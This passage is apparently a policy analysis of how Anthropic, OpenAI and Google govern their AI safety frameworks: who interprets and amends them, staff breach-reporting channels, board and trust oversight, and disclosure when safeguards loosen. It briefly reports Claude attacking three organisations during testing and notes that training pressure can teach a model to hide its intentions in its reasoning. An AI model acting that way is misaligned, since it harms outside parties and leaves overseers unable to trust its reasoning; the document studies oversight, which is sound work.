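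In July 2026, for example, Anthropic had to decide whether a model would meet its threshold for automated AI research if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress were slowing down. It decided that the model would not, and wrote that answer into version 3.4 of its framework with an explanation. Outsiders can therefore read the answer and disagree with it. If the RSO had settled the matter as a judgment call, they might never have learned that the question had come up.

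Kaplan is also chief science officer, which adds to the difficulty. He presumably has a large part in the research that produces the models, and as RSO he then has to decide whether they are safe enough to release. The EU code's preferred arrangement would avoid this overlap.

The best argument for Anthropic's choice is that only a senior person can stop a launch. Delay costs money and may let a competitor get ahead, so a compliance officer several levels down could be ignored or hear about the plan too late. A co-founder understands the technology, hears about plans early and has less to fear from an argument with the chief executive. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. Its heads of preparedness had a prominent title but no formal say over releases, and the company repeatedly moved them or reorganised the work around them. One former senior employee told a journalist that Mądry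 had once been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

This is a good reason to give the veto to someone senior, but a much weaker reason to have the same person interpret the rules and handle complaints about them. Anthropic could leave Kaplan's approval power as it is and have a director, or an executive outside research, rule on disputed interpretations and publish the important rulings. That would slow some decisions, and whoever made the rulings would need enough technical knowledge to disagree with Kaplan. These drawbacks seem small compared with the benefit of having someone other than the RSO decide what the RSO's rules mean.

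It is also hard to tell how much seniority has helped in practice. Anthropic must publish the Risk Reports that its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve, but it has no general duty to disclose the launches they reject, so an RSO could have stopped several launches or none without outsiders knowing.

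## How can staff report a breach, and what happens to the report?

An employee who suspects that the RSO approved a launch on a strained reading of the rules would probably start by asking a colleague or a manager. A formal channel is for cases where that fails or where the manager made the decision. Anthropic has a channel specifically for breaches of its RSP. OpenAI covers breaches of its Preparedness Framework in a general policy on raising concerns. Google says its internal policies cover breaches of its framework, but it does not appear to have published those policies.

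### One report at Anthropic

An engineer at Anthropic might notice that a monitoring system described in the latest Risk Report has been off for a month. This may or may not be a breach, because in version 3.4 of the RSP Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or to track noteworthy changes and disclose them, generally in a later report. The engineer cannot tell whether anyone is tracking this change.

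Anthropic released its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy internally in February 2026 and published it in March. The policy lets the engineer ask informally first. An informal inquiry does not trigger an investigation, so the engineer can raise the question without accusing anyone, and may learn that the change is already in the draft of the next Risk Report. But the RSP's duties to investigate, keep a record and update the board apply to "reports", and an inquiry may not count as one. If the engineer receives a reassuring answer and doesn't file a report, the board could remain unaware of a real breach.

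An engineer who is not reassured can make a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. The hotline uses software from an outside company, NAVEX, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a first assessment by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. In 2024, an Anthropic employee said publicly that staff could reach the hotline from a personal device, even after leaving the company. Anyone who filed a report received a password to log back in and answer questions, which helps an investigator follow up on a vague report.

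An anonymous report may still reveal who made it. If only four people knew that the monitoring was off, for example, their manager can probably guess who reported it. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches from retaliation, and California's whistleblower protections may also apply.

The compliance team triages the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or another leader investigates. Anthropic has committed to investigate promptly, take proportionate corrective action if the report is substantiated, and document the report and the findings.

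Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly only if a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. If the investigator finds that someone turned the monitoring off by mistake and that little harm could have resulted, the case probably would not qualify. The board should still learn of it from a quarterly update, which covers all reports of potential noncompliance, including unsubstantiated ones.

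The quarterly update is the part of the procedure best suited to catching drift. A director who reads about a fifth minor monitoring lapse in a year can ask why the lapses keep happening, even if none was serious. How well this works depends on how much detail the directors get, which the RSP does not specify.

Public notice is optional even for a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Some discretion is reasonable, since a notice could reveal a security weakness or help colleagues identify the reporter, but the company decides for itself when those reasons apply.

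### Who receives a complaint about the people in charge?

Anthropic had an anonymous reporting channel for about a year and a half before it published the channel's rules. Under the first public version, published in December 2025, reports went to the RSO, and reports about the RSO's own behaviour went to the company's president. Anthropic says the February 2026 version adds reporting channels and the informal route, and brings the policy into line with version 3.0 of the RSP. Triage by the compliance team also appears to be new. It makes a report harder for the RSO to ignore, because someone else knows the report exists.

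Version 3.4 of the RSP adds two safeguards governing who receives a report. The recipients staff can choose from must include at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

These rules work less well for a complaint that also involves the chief executive, Dario Amodei. He and the RSO jointly approve Risk Reports and the plans that depend on them, so a complaint about an approval is likely to concern both of them. The RSP has no special rule for complaints about the chief executive. Because he sits on the board, the wording would even allow him to receive a complaint about the RSO as a board member. The president, Daniela Amodei, is his sister. In the 2024 discussion, the Anthropic employee accepted that some colleagues might be uncomfortable complaining to her about him, and offered to suggest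 adding another board member as a recipient. Anthropic could largely solve the problem by naming as the recipient a non-executive director elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

Staff's ability to report a breach also depends on what they can see. Anthropic used to promise all staff with regular clearance an unredacted copy of each Risk Report. Since July 2026 it has promised the unredacted text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information, which is reasonable, but fewer people can now check the most sensitive passages against what they see at work.

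### Breaches of the framework and breaches of the law

Anthropic's policy covers suspected breaches of the RSP, and other policies cover illegal conduct and other misconduct. AIWI found in December 2025 that Anthropic had not published those other policies. An employee may not know which policy applies, particularly since Anthropic now has two safety frameworks. The RSP remains voluntary, and Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with California's SB 53.

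An engineer could report a breach of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) even if the breach broke no law. In the December version of its policy, Anthropic said it considered internal reports of RSP noncompliance legally protected from retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) could not tell what legal basis the company had in mind. If a court disagreed that such reports were protected, an engineer who reported only a breach of the voluntary framework might have to rely on Anthropic's own promise not to retaliate.

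Anthropic's narrow policy does have an advantage. Because it is written for breaches of the framework, an employee can report a missed deadline without having to show that anything illegal or dangerous happened.

### How OpenAI would handle the same report

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy applies to everyone who works for the company, including contractors, and covers misconduct, illegal acts and the safety of its products. The current version, dated 12 January 2026, gives "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as its first example of an "AI Safety Concern" (OpenAI, 2026). The first published version, from October 2024, focused on misconduct (OpenAI, 2024).

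OpenAI encourages an engineer who finds a required safeguard switched off to raise it in ordinary discussions first, because the company thinks safety questions usually need a lot of context. The engineer can also go to the Compliance team at any time, directly or through the Integrity Line, a hotline that allows anonymous reports and replies.

OpenAI's response depends on how it classifies the report. If the report alleges misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days, assigns an investigator without a conflict of interest, and gives an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. Serious cases may go to the board's Audit Committee.

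An AI Safety Concern gets a lighter review. Compliance consults subject experts and checks whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If so, it can close the matter; otherwise, it can escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell the person who reported the concern when the review ends, but sets no deadline for this kind of case.

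A breach of the Preparedness Framework could fall into either category. OpenAI counts "intentional violations" of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so an employee who knowingly skipped a required test might face an investigation. A team that skipped the test because everyone had come to see it as unnecessary would more likely get the lighter review.

This is a serious weakness in a channel meant to catch drift, which is often unintentional. Before the Challenger disaster, the right people at NASA approved each new level of damage, so a review like OpenAI's could have found nothing wrong with the process behind any one of those decisions.

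OpenAI has a fair argument for treating safety concerns differently. Many are disagreements about uncertain risks, and an investigator looking for a culprit might discourage staff from discussing them. But whether the company followed its framework is often a narrower question than whether a model is safe. OpenAI could keep the light review for disagreements about risk and promise a written finding whenever someone alleges a breach of the framework, intentional or not.

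AIWI reviewed both versions of OpenAI's policy and discussed the first with the company. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive published by a frontier AI company and judges that OpenAI at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI welcomed the central role for Compliance because the legal team, which has to protect the company, had been heavily involved before. But it found no way to appeal the outcome, no direct route to the SSC and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. The policy does not mention the monthly updates to reporters or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, although OpenAI may provide them anyway.

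### What Google offers

Google has a public code of conduct and several internal policies on whistleblowing. Most of what outsiders know about how these apply to AI comes from the company's survey answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

The system Google described in those answers is stronger on paper than OpenAI's. Google said its policy explicitly covers violations of its public AI safety framework, pressure to compromise safety standards, and discrepancies between its public claims and its internal practices. Staff can report anonymously. The people who handle reports can investigate senior management without asking permission and can hire outside experts. Google also said it acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses those deadlines, staff may escalate the report inside the company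 or to regulators.

It is hard to give these survey answers much weight without the underlying text, because the questions were multiple-choice and a company can tick "explicitly covered" based only on a general clause about obeying company policies. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their policies, so outsiders can find gaps such as the one between misconduct and safety concerns. Google's policy may or may not have similar gaps. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not respond when a journalist asked whether it would publish an AI whistleblowing policy.

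| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes, for breaches of the RSP | Yes, for misconduct and safety concerns | Code of conduct; detailed policies are internal |
| Covers breaches of the safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its own account |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its own account |
| Response to an alleged framework breach | Investigation | Investigation if it counts as misconduct, otherwise a lighter review | Investigation, by its own account |
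| What the board hears | Quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of serious substantiated ones | Escalation of some cases; no regular updates promised in the policy | Unclear |

### Can staff speak publicly instead?

A company has more reason to take an internal report seriously if the person who made it can also raise the concern outside. Non-disparagement terms weaken that incentive by forbidding the person to criticise the company.

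In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI barred former employees from ever criticising it, and that those who refused to sign an agreement to this effect could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* covered the report alongside a June open letter from AI company employees. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies not to retaliate against people who criticised a company over risks, and to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns.

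Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous language from its agreements. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company also pointed to its anonymous hotline in response to the open letter. OpenAI (2026) dates that hotline, the Integrity Line, to April 2024, slightly before the scandal.

In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower payments and could penalise them for raising concerns with federal authorities (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* summarises the complaint). OpenAI said it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. In October, it published its policy on raising concerns.

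By late 2025, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that its employment, separation and settlement agreements no longer contained non-disparagement clauses, except where someone had entered a mutual agreement with the company. It still has confidentiality clauses that can restrict public disclosure, with exceptions for reports made internally or to regulators. A former employee can therefore publicly criticize OpenAI's approach to safety, but may not be free to publish internal documents that support the criticism.

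In its RSP, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations in a way that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must leave people free to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. Allowing disclosure is useful because a secret clause could deter people for years without outsiders finding out. The promise does not mention confidentiality agreements, so it may not help someone whose concern rests on confidential information.

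Google told the Future of Life Institute that some of its agreements contain non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that limit public disclosure, but that these clauses do not restrict reports inside the company or to regulators. The survey question asked about both kinds of clause together, so it is unclear from the answer whether Google restricts criticism or only the release of confidential information.

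### Does anyone use these channels?

None of the three companies appears to have published a count of reports about its safety framework, a summary of their outcomes or notice of a substantiated case. In its December 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to monitor and review compliance with the policy, including through external reviews, but did not commit to publishing the results.

The best evidence comes from an outside review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It covers Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk, the risk that its models would act against the company's interests in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about the assessment or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) related to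 sabotage risks or its measures against them.

This is informative but limited, because it covers one area of risk up to October 2025 and METR did not describe any independent check of the answer. The same review also shows that an absence of reports can prove little. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The mistake was not necessarily a breach of the RSP, but it was relevant to safety and came to light because an outsider asked.

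Anthropic's review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy found several shortfalls, including late tests. The company's account does not mention any staff member reporting them.

After Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing, Representative Greg Casar asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that such an incident could happen. In a follow-up letter, his office listed this among the questions it said Anthropic had failed to answer fully. The letter does not show that anyone gave a warning, or that a warning would have gone through the formal channel.

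The lack of publicly known reports has several possible explanations. There may have been few breaches, or staff may have settled them in conversation, as the Anthropic employee said happened with minor questions in 2024. The companies may have received reports and kept them private. Or staff may not use the channels. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy. It also cites a finding that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. This suggests that using an internal channel carries some risk, but it doesn't measure the odds of retaliation, since most people report internally first and a company cannot easily punish someone it doesn't know has reported.

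The lack of public complaints is slightly better evidence against large breaches than against small ones. OpenAI staff went to the press and to regulators in 2024, so a flagrant violation known to dozens of people would have a fair chance of leaking. But few people would risk their careers over a test that finished three days late or a monitor that was off for a month.

Published figures on internal reports would help. AIWI recommends tracking the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and reporters' satisfaction with the process. A rise in reports could mean more breaches or more trust in the channel. Several years without reports at a company with thousands of staff would suggest an unused channel more than perfect compliance. California's annual summaries will not resolve these ambiguities, because they will cover reports to the state and need not show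 what staff told their own company.

Anthropic already has to prepare quarterly updates for its board, so it would take little extra work to publish how many reports it receives each year and how many are substantiated. If even those figures might identify someone, the company could give them to the outside reviewers who check its compliance and let the reviewers state whether it had handled the reports as promised.

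## Who has to approve a change to the framework?

Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its Responsible Scaling Policy. At OpenAI, the chief executive can approve a change to the Preparedness Framework, but the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year but does not say publicly who has to approve a new version.

### Consulting, approving and vetoing

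Suppose a company wants to raise a capability threshold just before it releases a model that would cross it. If the company only has to consult a group of trustees, it can go ahead even if they all object. If it needs their approval, the old threshold stays in force until they agree. If they have a veto, the new threshold takes effect unless they block it.

Approval and veto rights differ most when trustees don't act, because a proposal they never review stalls if it needs their approval but takes effect if they only have a veto. This matters for drift because small changes are the easiest to ignore. A right to be consulted can give trustees more influence than it appears to if they also have power over the decision-makers, such as the power to remove them.

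### What the companies have written down

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The procedure is the same whether the change corrects one definition or rewrites the whole framework. Anthropic does not have to publish a draft, the trust's advice or the board's vote, so outsiders may first hear of a change on the day it takes effect.

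Anthropic's changelog is also least informative about the largest change, the rewrite of February 2026. That entry is two sentences long and links to an explanation elsewhere. By late May 2026, Anthropic had posted redlines (copies with every edit marked) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for the rewrite. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but a list of the dropped commitments would have been useful.

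OpenAI has two frameworks, each with its own procedure for approving changes. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, as with recommendations about releases.

OpenAI lets a longer list of people, including the SAG, the general counsel and "executive leadership", propose updates to its Frontier Governance Framework. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the framework needs. OpenAI presents material updates to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes its changes and reasons within 30 days. It does not promise to wait for either body to agree, or say who gives final approval. OpenAI also judges which updates are material, and therefore which ones it has to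 present to the SSC and the Irish directors.

Google DeepMind discloses the least. It sends the results of its yearly review to internal governance bodies, but does not disclose who can propose a change, who must approve it or whether anyone outside management has a say. Google may have told the European Commission more, because signatories of the EU code must describe their approval procedures in the framework they give to the AI Office.

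| Framework | Who proposes changes | Who hears about them or advises | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP | Chief executive and RSO | LTBT, which the board must consult | Board |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not specified | SAG, which makes a recommendation | Chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse the decision |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | SAG and several senior officials | SSC and the Irish board, for material updates | Not specified |
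| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Not specified | Internal governance bodies, which receive the yearly review | Not specified |

California's law may not fill these gaps, because it only requires a company to justify material changes to the framework it uses to comply with the law. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for this, and Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework. Either company might therefore be able to loosen its better-known framework without having to justify the change under the law, as long as it didn't change the compliance framework.

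### Who sits on Anthropic's trust and board

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's five trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names four trustees and reports that the fifth seat is empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve. The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026.

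The trustees' main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board, and Anthropic phased it in. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an earlier charter, under which the last phase was due by May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust formed a majority of its board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has tracked the trust, noted that one of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down on 22 May. Kreps's departure ended the majority after just over five weeks.

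The board seat was still empty in early October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described a board of six. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. The charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie. Dario Amodei could therefore have proposed an amendment to the RSP, voted for it as a director and then broken a 3–3 tie against the trust-elected directors.

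There is no sign that this has happened, and the trustees could rule it out by filling the vacancy. But the seat appears to have been empty when version 3.4 took effect in July, so Anthropic amended its policy at least once without the trust-elected majority that is supposed to protect it.

The trustees can directly stop only a few decisions. Under the RSP, Anthropic needs the trust's approval only for its choice of external reviewers and for Risk Reports that depend heavily on the danger from competitors' models. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic also said in its October 2026 IPO filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) nevertheless credits them with the power to stop company decisions in general.

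### The founders' share and the trust's own rules

The same share sale will give Anthropic's founders a new kind of control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes will split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

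Stockholders do not vote on the RSP, so the founders' share affects amendments only indirectly. The founders include Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who is probably still the RSO, so the two people who propose amendments will have a say in electing some of the directors who approve them.

The trust's own powers can also be amended. Its outside counsel described three routes in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Counsel called this last route a failsafe against the trustees and said the required majority would grow over time.

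Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, but the provision that lets stockholders override the trust must be in it, because loops found none in the company's charter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the share sale filing that the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the trust. Employees are to receive a class of stock that carries votes only on certain matters.

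If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors alone probably cannot dismantle the trust to speed up product releases. That protection is valuable as Anthropic goes public, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected to put growing pressure on the company's structure. But the trust would be less secure against the founders, who run the company it is supposed to oversee.

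### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's SSC has gained a power that the Preparedness Framework does not mention. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation under the control of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to oppose the plan. They agreed not to, on conditions that included the following:

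- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit.
- The SSC can require extra safeguards and can halt a release, even if the model's risk is within the company's thresholds.
- The SSC's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's, and may observe the corporation's board meetings.
- On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must leave stockholders' financial interests aside.

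The SSC's power to halt a release makes it considerably stronger than it appears in the Preparedness Framework, which lets only the full board overrule leadership. This power also makes loosening the framework less useful to OpenAI, because the SSC could still stop a model if the chief executive raised a threshold to let it through.

However, the conditions do not require the SSC to approve changes to either framework. To intervene, the committee has to notice that a change matters and then decide to act, possibly months later, when the change loosens the requirements for a model. The committee would also find it harder to ask for more safeguards if an amendment had removed the written rule requiring them.

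The condition on directors' duties may matter more in the long run. When Anthropic's directors vote on an amendment, they must balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public benefit purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider profit at all when deciding safety questions. Outsiders would struggle to prove that a director had broken this rule, but it gives a director who opposes a looser threshold a good legal argument.

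OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, which probably do not include ordinary edits to a safety framework. The conditions could change. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock market listing, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### What these bodies are known to have done

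If Anthropic followed its procedure, its board approved five versions of the RSP between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Nothing public shows that the board or the trust blocked any of them, altered a draft or sent one back. One set of edits is publicly traceable to people outside the company, who pointed out two unclear passages after the February rewrite. Anthropic clarified both in version 3.1.

Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, expanded the trust's role. Anthropic gave the trustees the right to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and a formal right to regular briefings. It did not say whether the trustees had asked for these powers. They are useful to a part-time body because an outside review can give trustees an assessment that doesn't come from the management they oversee.

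As of the August 2026 Risk Report, the trustees had not requested a review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought they should request one next time at the latest. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* listed an external review first among the things that would settle its questions about the report.

The trustees have not explained their decision. They may have waited because they had held the power for only a few months, and because METR reviewed part of the report, the section on automated research, without a request from them.

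OpenAI has disclosed even less about the SSC. It does not appear to have announced any case where the committee halted a release, required a safeguard or objected to a framework change. Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced any such case for its internal bodies either.

Executives may drop a proposal after a trustee or director objects in private, so the lack of public objections does not show that trustees and directors approve everything. Anthropic could, with little effort, make the trust's role visible by stating in each changelog entry whether the trust supported the change.

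### Is the trust a weak check?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early criticism of the trust from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, and Anthropic had not disclosed on what terms.

Critics have since also faulted the trustees' lack of expertise in AI safety. The first group of trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, but Kingston found in mid-2026 that the remaining trustees had little background in the risk of losing control of AI. Stubbs has since added scientific expertise, though in physics. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This gap matters for amendments because they often depend on technical definitions. A former central banker can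 ask sensible questions about a new threshold for automated AI research, but may not be able to tell whether the new wording exempts a model that the old wording would have covered.

Even the directors the trust elects may not side with it. Anthropic's general counsel said in 2024 that they owe duties to stockholders, as all other directors do.

Defenders of the trust can reply that choosing directors is about the strongest power anyone can have over a company. A board can dismiss the chief executive, and the trustees can remove directors who keep approving bad amendments. Anthropic's management therefore has a reason to take the trustees' advice seriously even when it isn't required to follow that advice. The trustees' power to elect directors also does not expire.

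There is also a case for the failsafe, because nobody outside the trust elects the trustees, who could be wrong or come to serve their own interests. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reported that the company saw the trust as a "modest experiment", and it is reasonable to keep a way to end it if it fails.

This reply is convincing for a sudden change of direction, such as a plan to abandon the RSP, but much less so for drift. Removing directors is a drastic step that could frighten investors and staff, so trustees are unlikely to take it over one reworded threshold. By the time a dozen small amendments add up to a serious change, the board has approved each one and the trustees have been consulted each time, so the trustees would find it awkward to call the combined result unacceptable.

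A smaller power for the trust would address the problem better. Anthropic already needs the trust's approval for certain Risk Reports, and it could also require that approval for any amendment that loosens the RSP. It could publish such amendments a month before they take effect to give staff and outsiders time to object.

Mowshowitz accepts that a company must sometimes relax a rule, because rules that nobody can relax have to be weak from the start. But he thinks the bar for changing a rule should be much higher than it is now, especially when a pending event would trigger the rule.

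The main difficulty would be deciding what counts as loosening. Anthropic called its April edits to the threshold for automated research a clarification, and a company can usually argue honestly that a new definition is more accurate. The trustees would have to decide for themselves whether a change loosens the framework, with technical advice from outside the company. Otherwise, the people proposing an amendment could avoid the stricter procedure by calling it a clarification.

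## When must a company justify loosening a safeguard?

A company's board can approve a looser rule without the company publicly explaining why, and some safeguards can be loosened with no rule change at all. For example, a company that has promised "strong" filters against biological misuse could rewrite the promise, install a weaker filter and call it strong under the existing wording, or argue that a weaker filter is enough because a competitor has none. Its framework may require an explanation in only one of these cases.

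### When the text changes

Anthropic promises to record the differences between versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it doesn't promise to explain them. It does explain many of its changes, and it published a separate post on the thinking behind the February 2026 rewrite, but some of its explanations lack detail. When it revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, it wrote in the changelog that the change was "to better track the threat model of concern". A reader can't tell from this whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach. Anthropic discussed the revision again in its August Risk Report.

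OpenAI promises to publish justifications for material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote for regulators. It makes no such promise for its Preparedness Framework, although it attached a list of changes, with some reasons, to version 2.

Google DeepMind lists six changes in version 3.1 of its framework but gives a purpose for only one, the higher security standard. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this was also the first version published without a press release, and Google DeepMind does not appear to have written a separate document for regulators. If it has not, California's duty to justify material changes applies directly to its main framework, and if a future change loosens that framework, listing the change without a reason may not be enough.

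### When only the practice changes

Anthropic has the most developed rule for changes that leave the framework's text alone. It promises to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, including temporary ones, and to discuss how they affected overall risk. The automated research chapter of its February 2026 Risk Report already had a section for such changes. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had not covered some contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web.

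Anthropic's duty is mainly to disclose. It has to say how a change affected risk, but not why it made the change or whether it considered alternatives. The closest thing to a limit is an expectation that it "should make a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. Temporary changes are exempt, and Anthropic does not say how long a change can last and still count as temporary.

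Disclosure can come late because a Risk Report may stop covering events 30 days before publication, and the next one may follow six months later. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard just after the cutoff, the public might not hear about it for almost seven months. Anthropic also promises to publish analyses between Risk Reports in response to a significantly more capable or riskier model, but weakening a safeguard on an existing model does not clearly require one.

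Anthropic has a related rule for safeguards it has not built yet. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap publicly lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which the company describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it will strive not to make goals less ambitious simply because it failed to reach them. It must also discuss changed and missed goals in its Risk Reports, which at least makes it awkward to drop a goal quietly.

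OpenAI's duties depend on whether a change undermines an earlier judgment. For each safeguard on a model with dangerous capabilities, OpenAI chooses how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach. If a significant change in how OpenAI offers the model makes the existing Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable", the Preparedness Framework applies again and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the model. A smaller change may not trigger this review.

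In its newer framework, OpenAI also promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could make that justification fail. This is useful because staff have to write down in advance what would change their minds. But OpenAI does not promise to publish those conditions. Every six months, it also considers whether to update its report on its most capable models, and it treats an update as unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. A company can loosen safeguards without changing capabilities, so this check could miss the loosening. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI must still update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its original justification.

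Google DeepMind staff may revise safeguards after release based on what they learn from monitoring. The company sends material updates to a safety case back to the "appropriate governance function", but it does not promise to tell the public about them.

### When the reason is a competitor

Suppose three companies sell models that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and two of them remove their filters. The third might argue that removing its filter would add little danger, because anyone with bad intentions can already use the other two. This marginal risk argument has some force, because a filter that attackers can easily avoid still inconveniences everybody else. But a company that would profit from a looser rule is a poor judge of how little harm the rule would do. GovAI warned that if Anthropic had kept both its old promise to pause and the exception for competitors, it would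 have had a "perverse incentive" to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't.

Anthropic had already broadened that exception. In its first policy, according to GovAI, Anthropic reserved it for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor who seemed likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could use it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

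The current policy has no exception of this kind, partly because Anthropic no longer promises to meet its most demanding standards alone. It regulates the argument instead. If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high, and it goes ahead partly because of a marginal risk argument, its Risk Report must cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
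- how that comparison affected its assessment of risk
- what benefits it expects from keeping its models available or building better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the comparison plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. But Anthropic does not define "major", so the Responsible Scaling Officer could decide that the comparison played only a supporting role, and approve the report with the chief executive, without the board or the Trust.

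Anthropic also makes three promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
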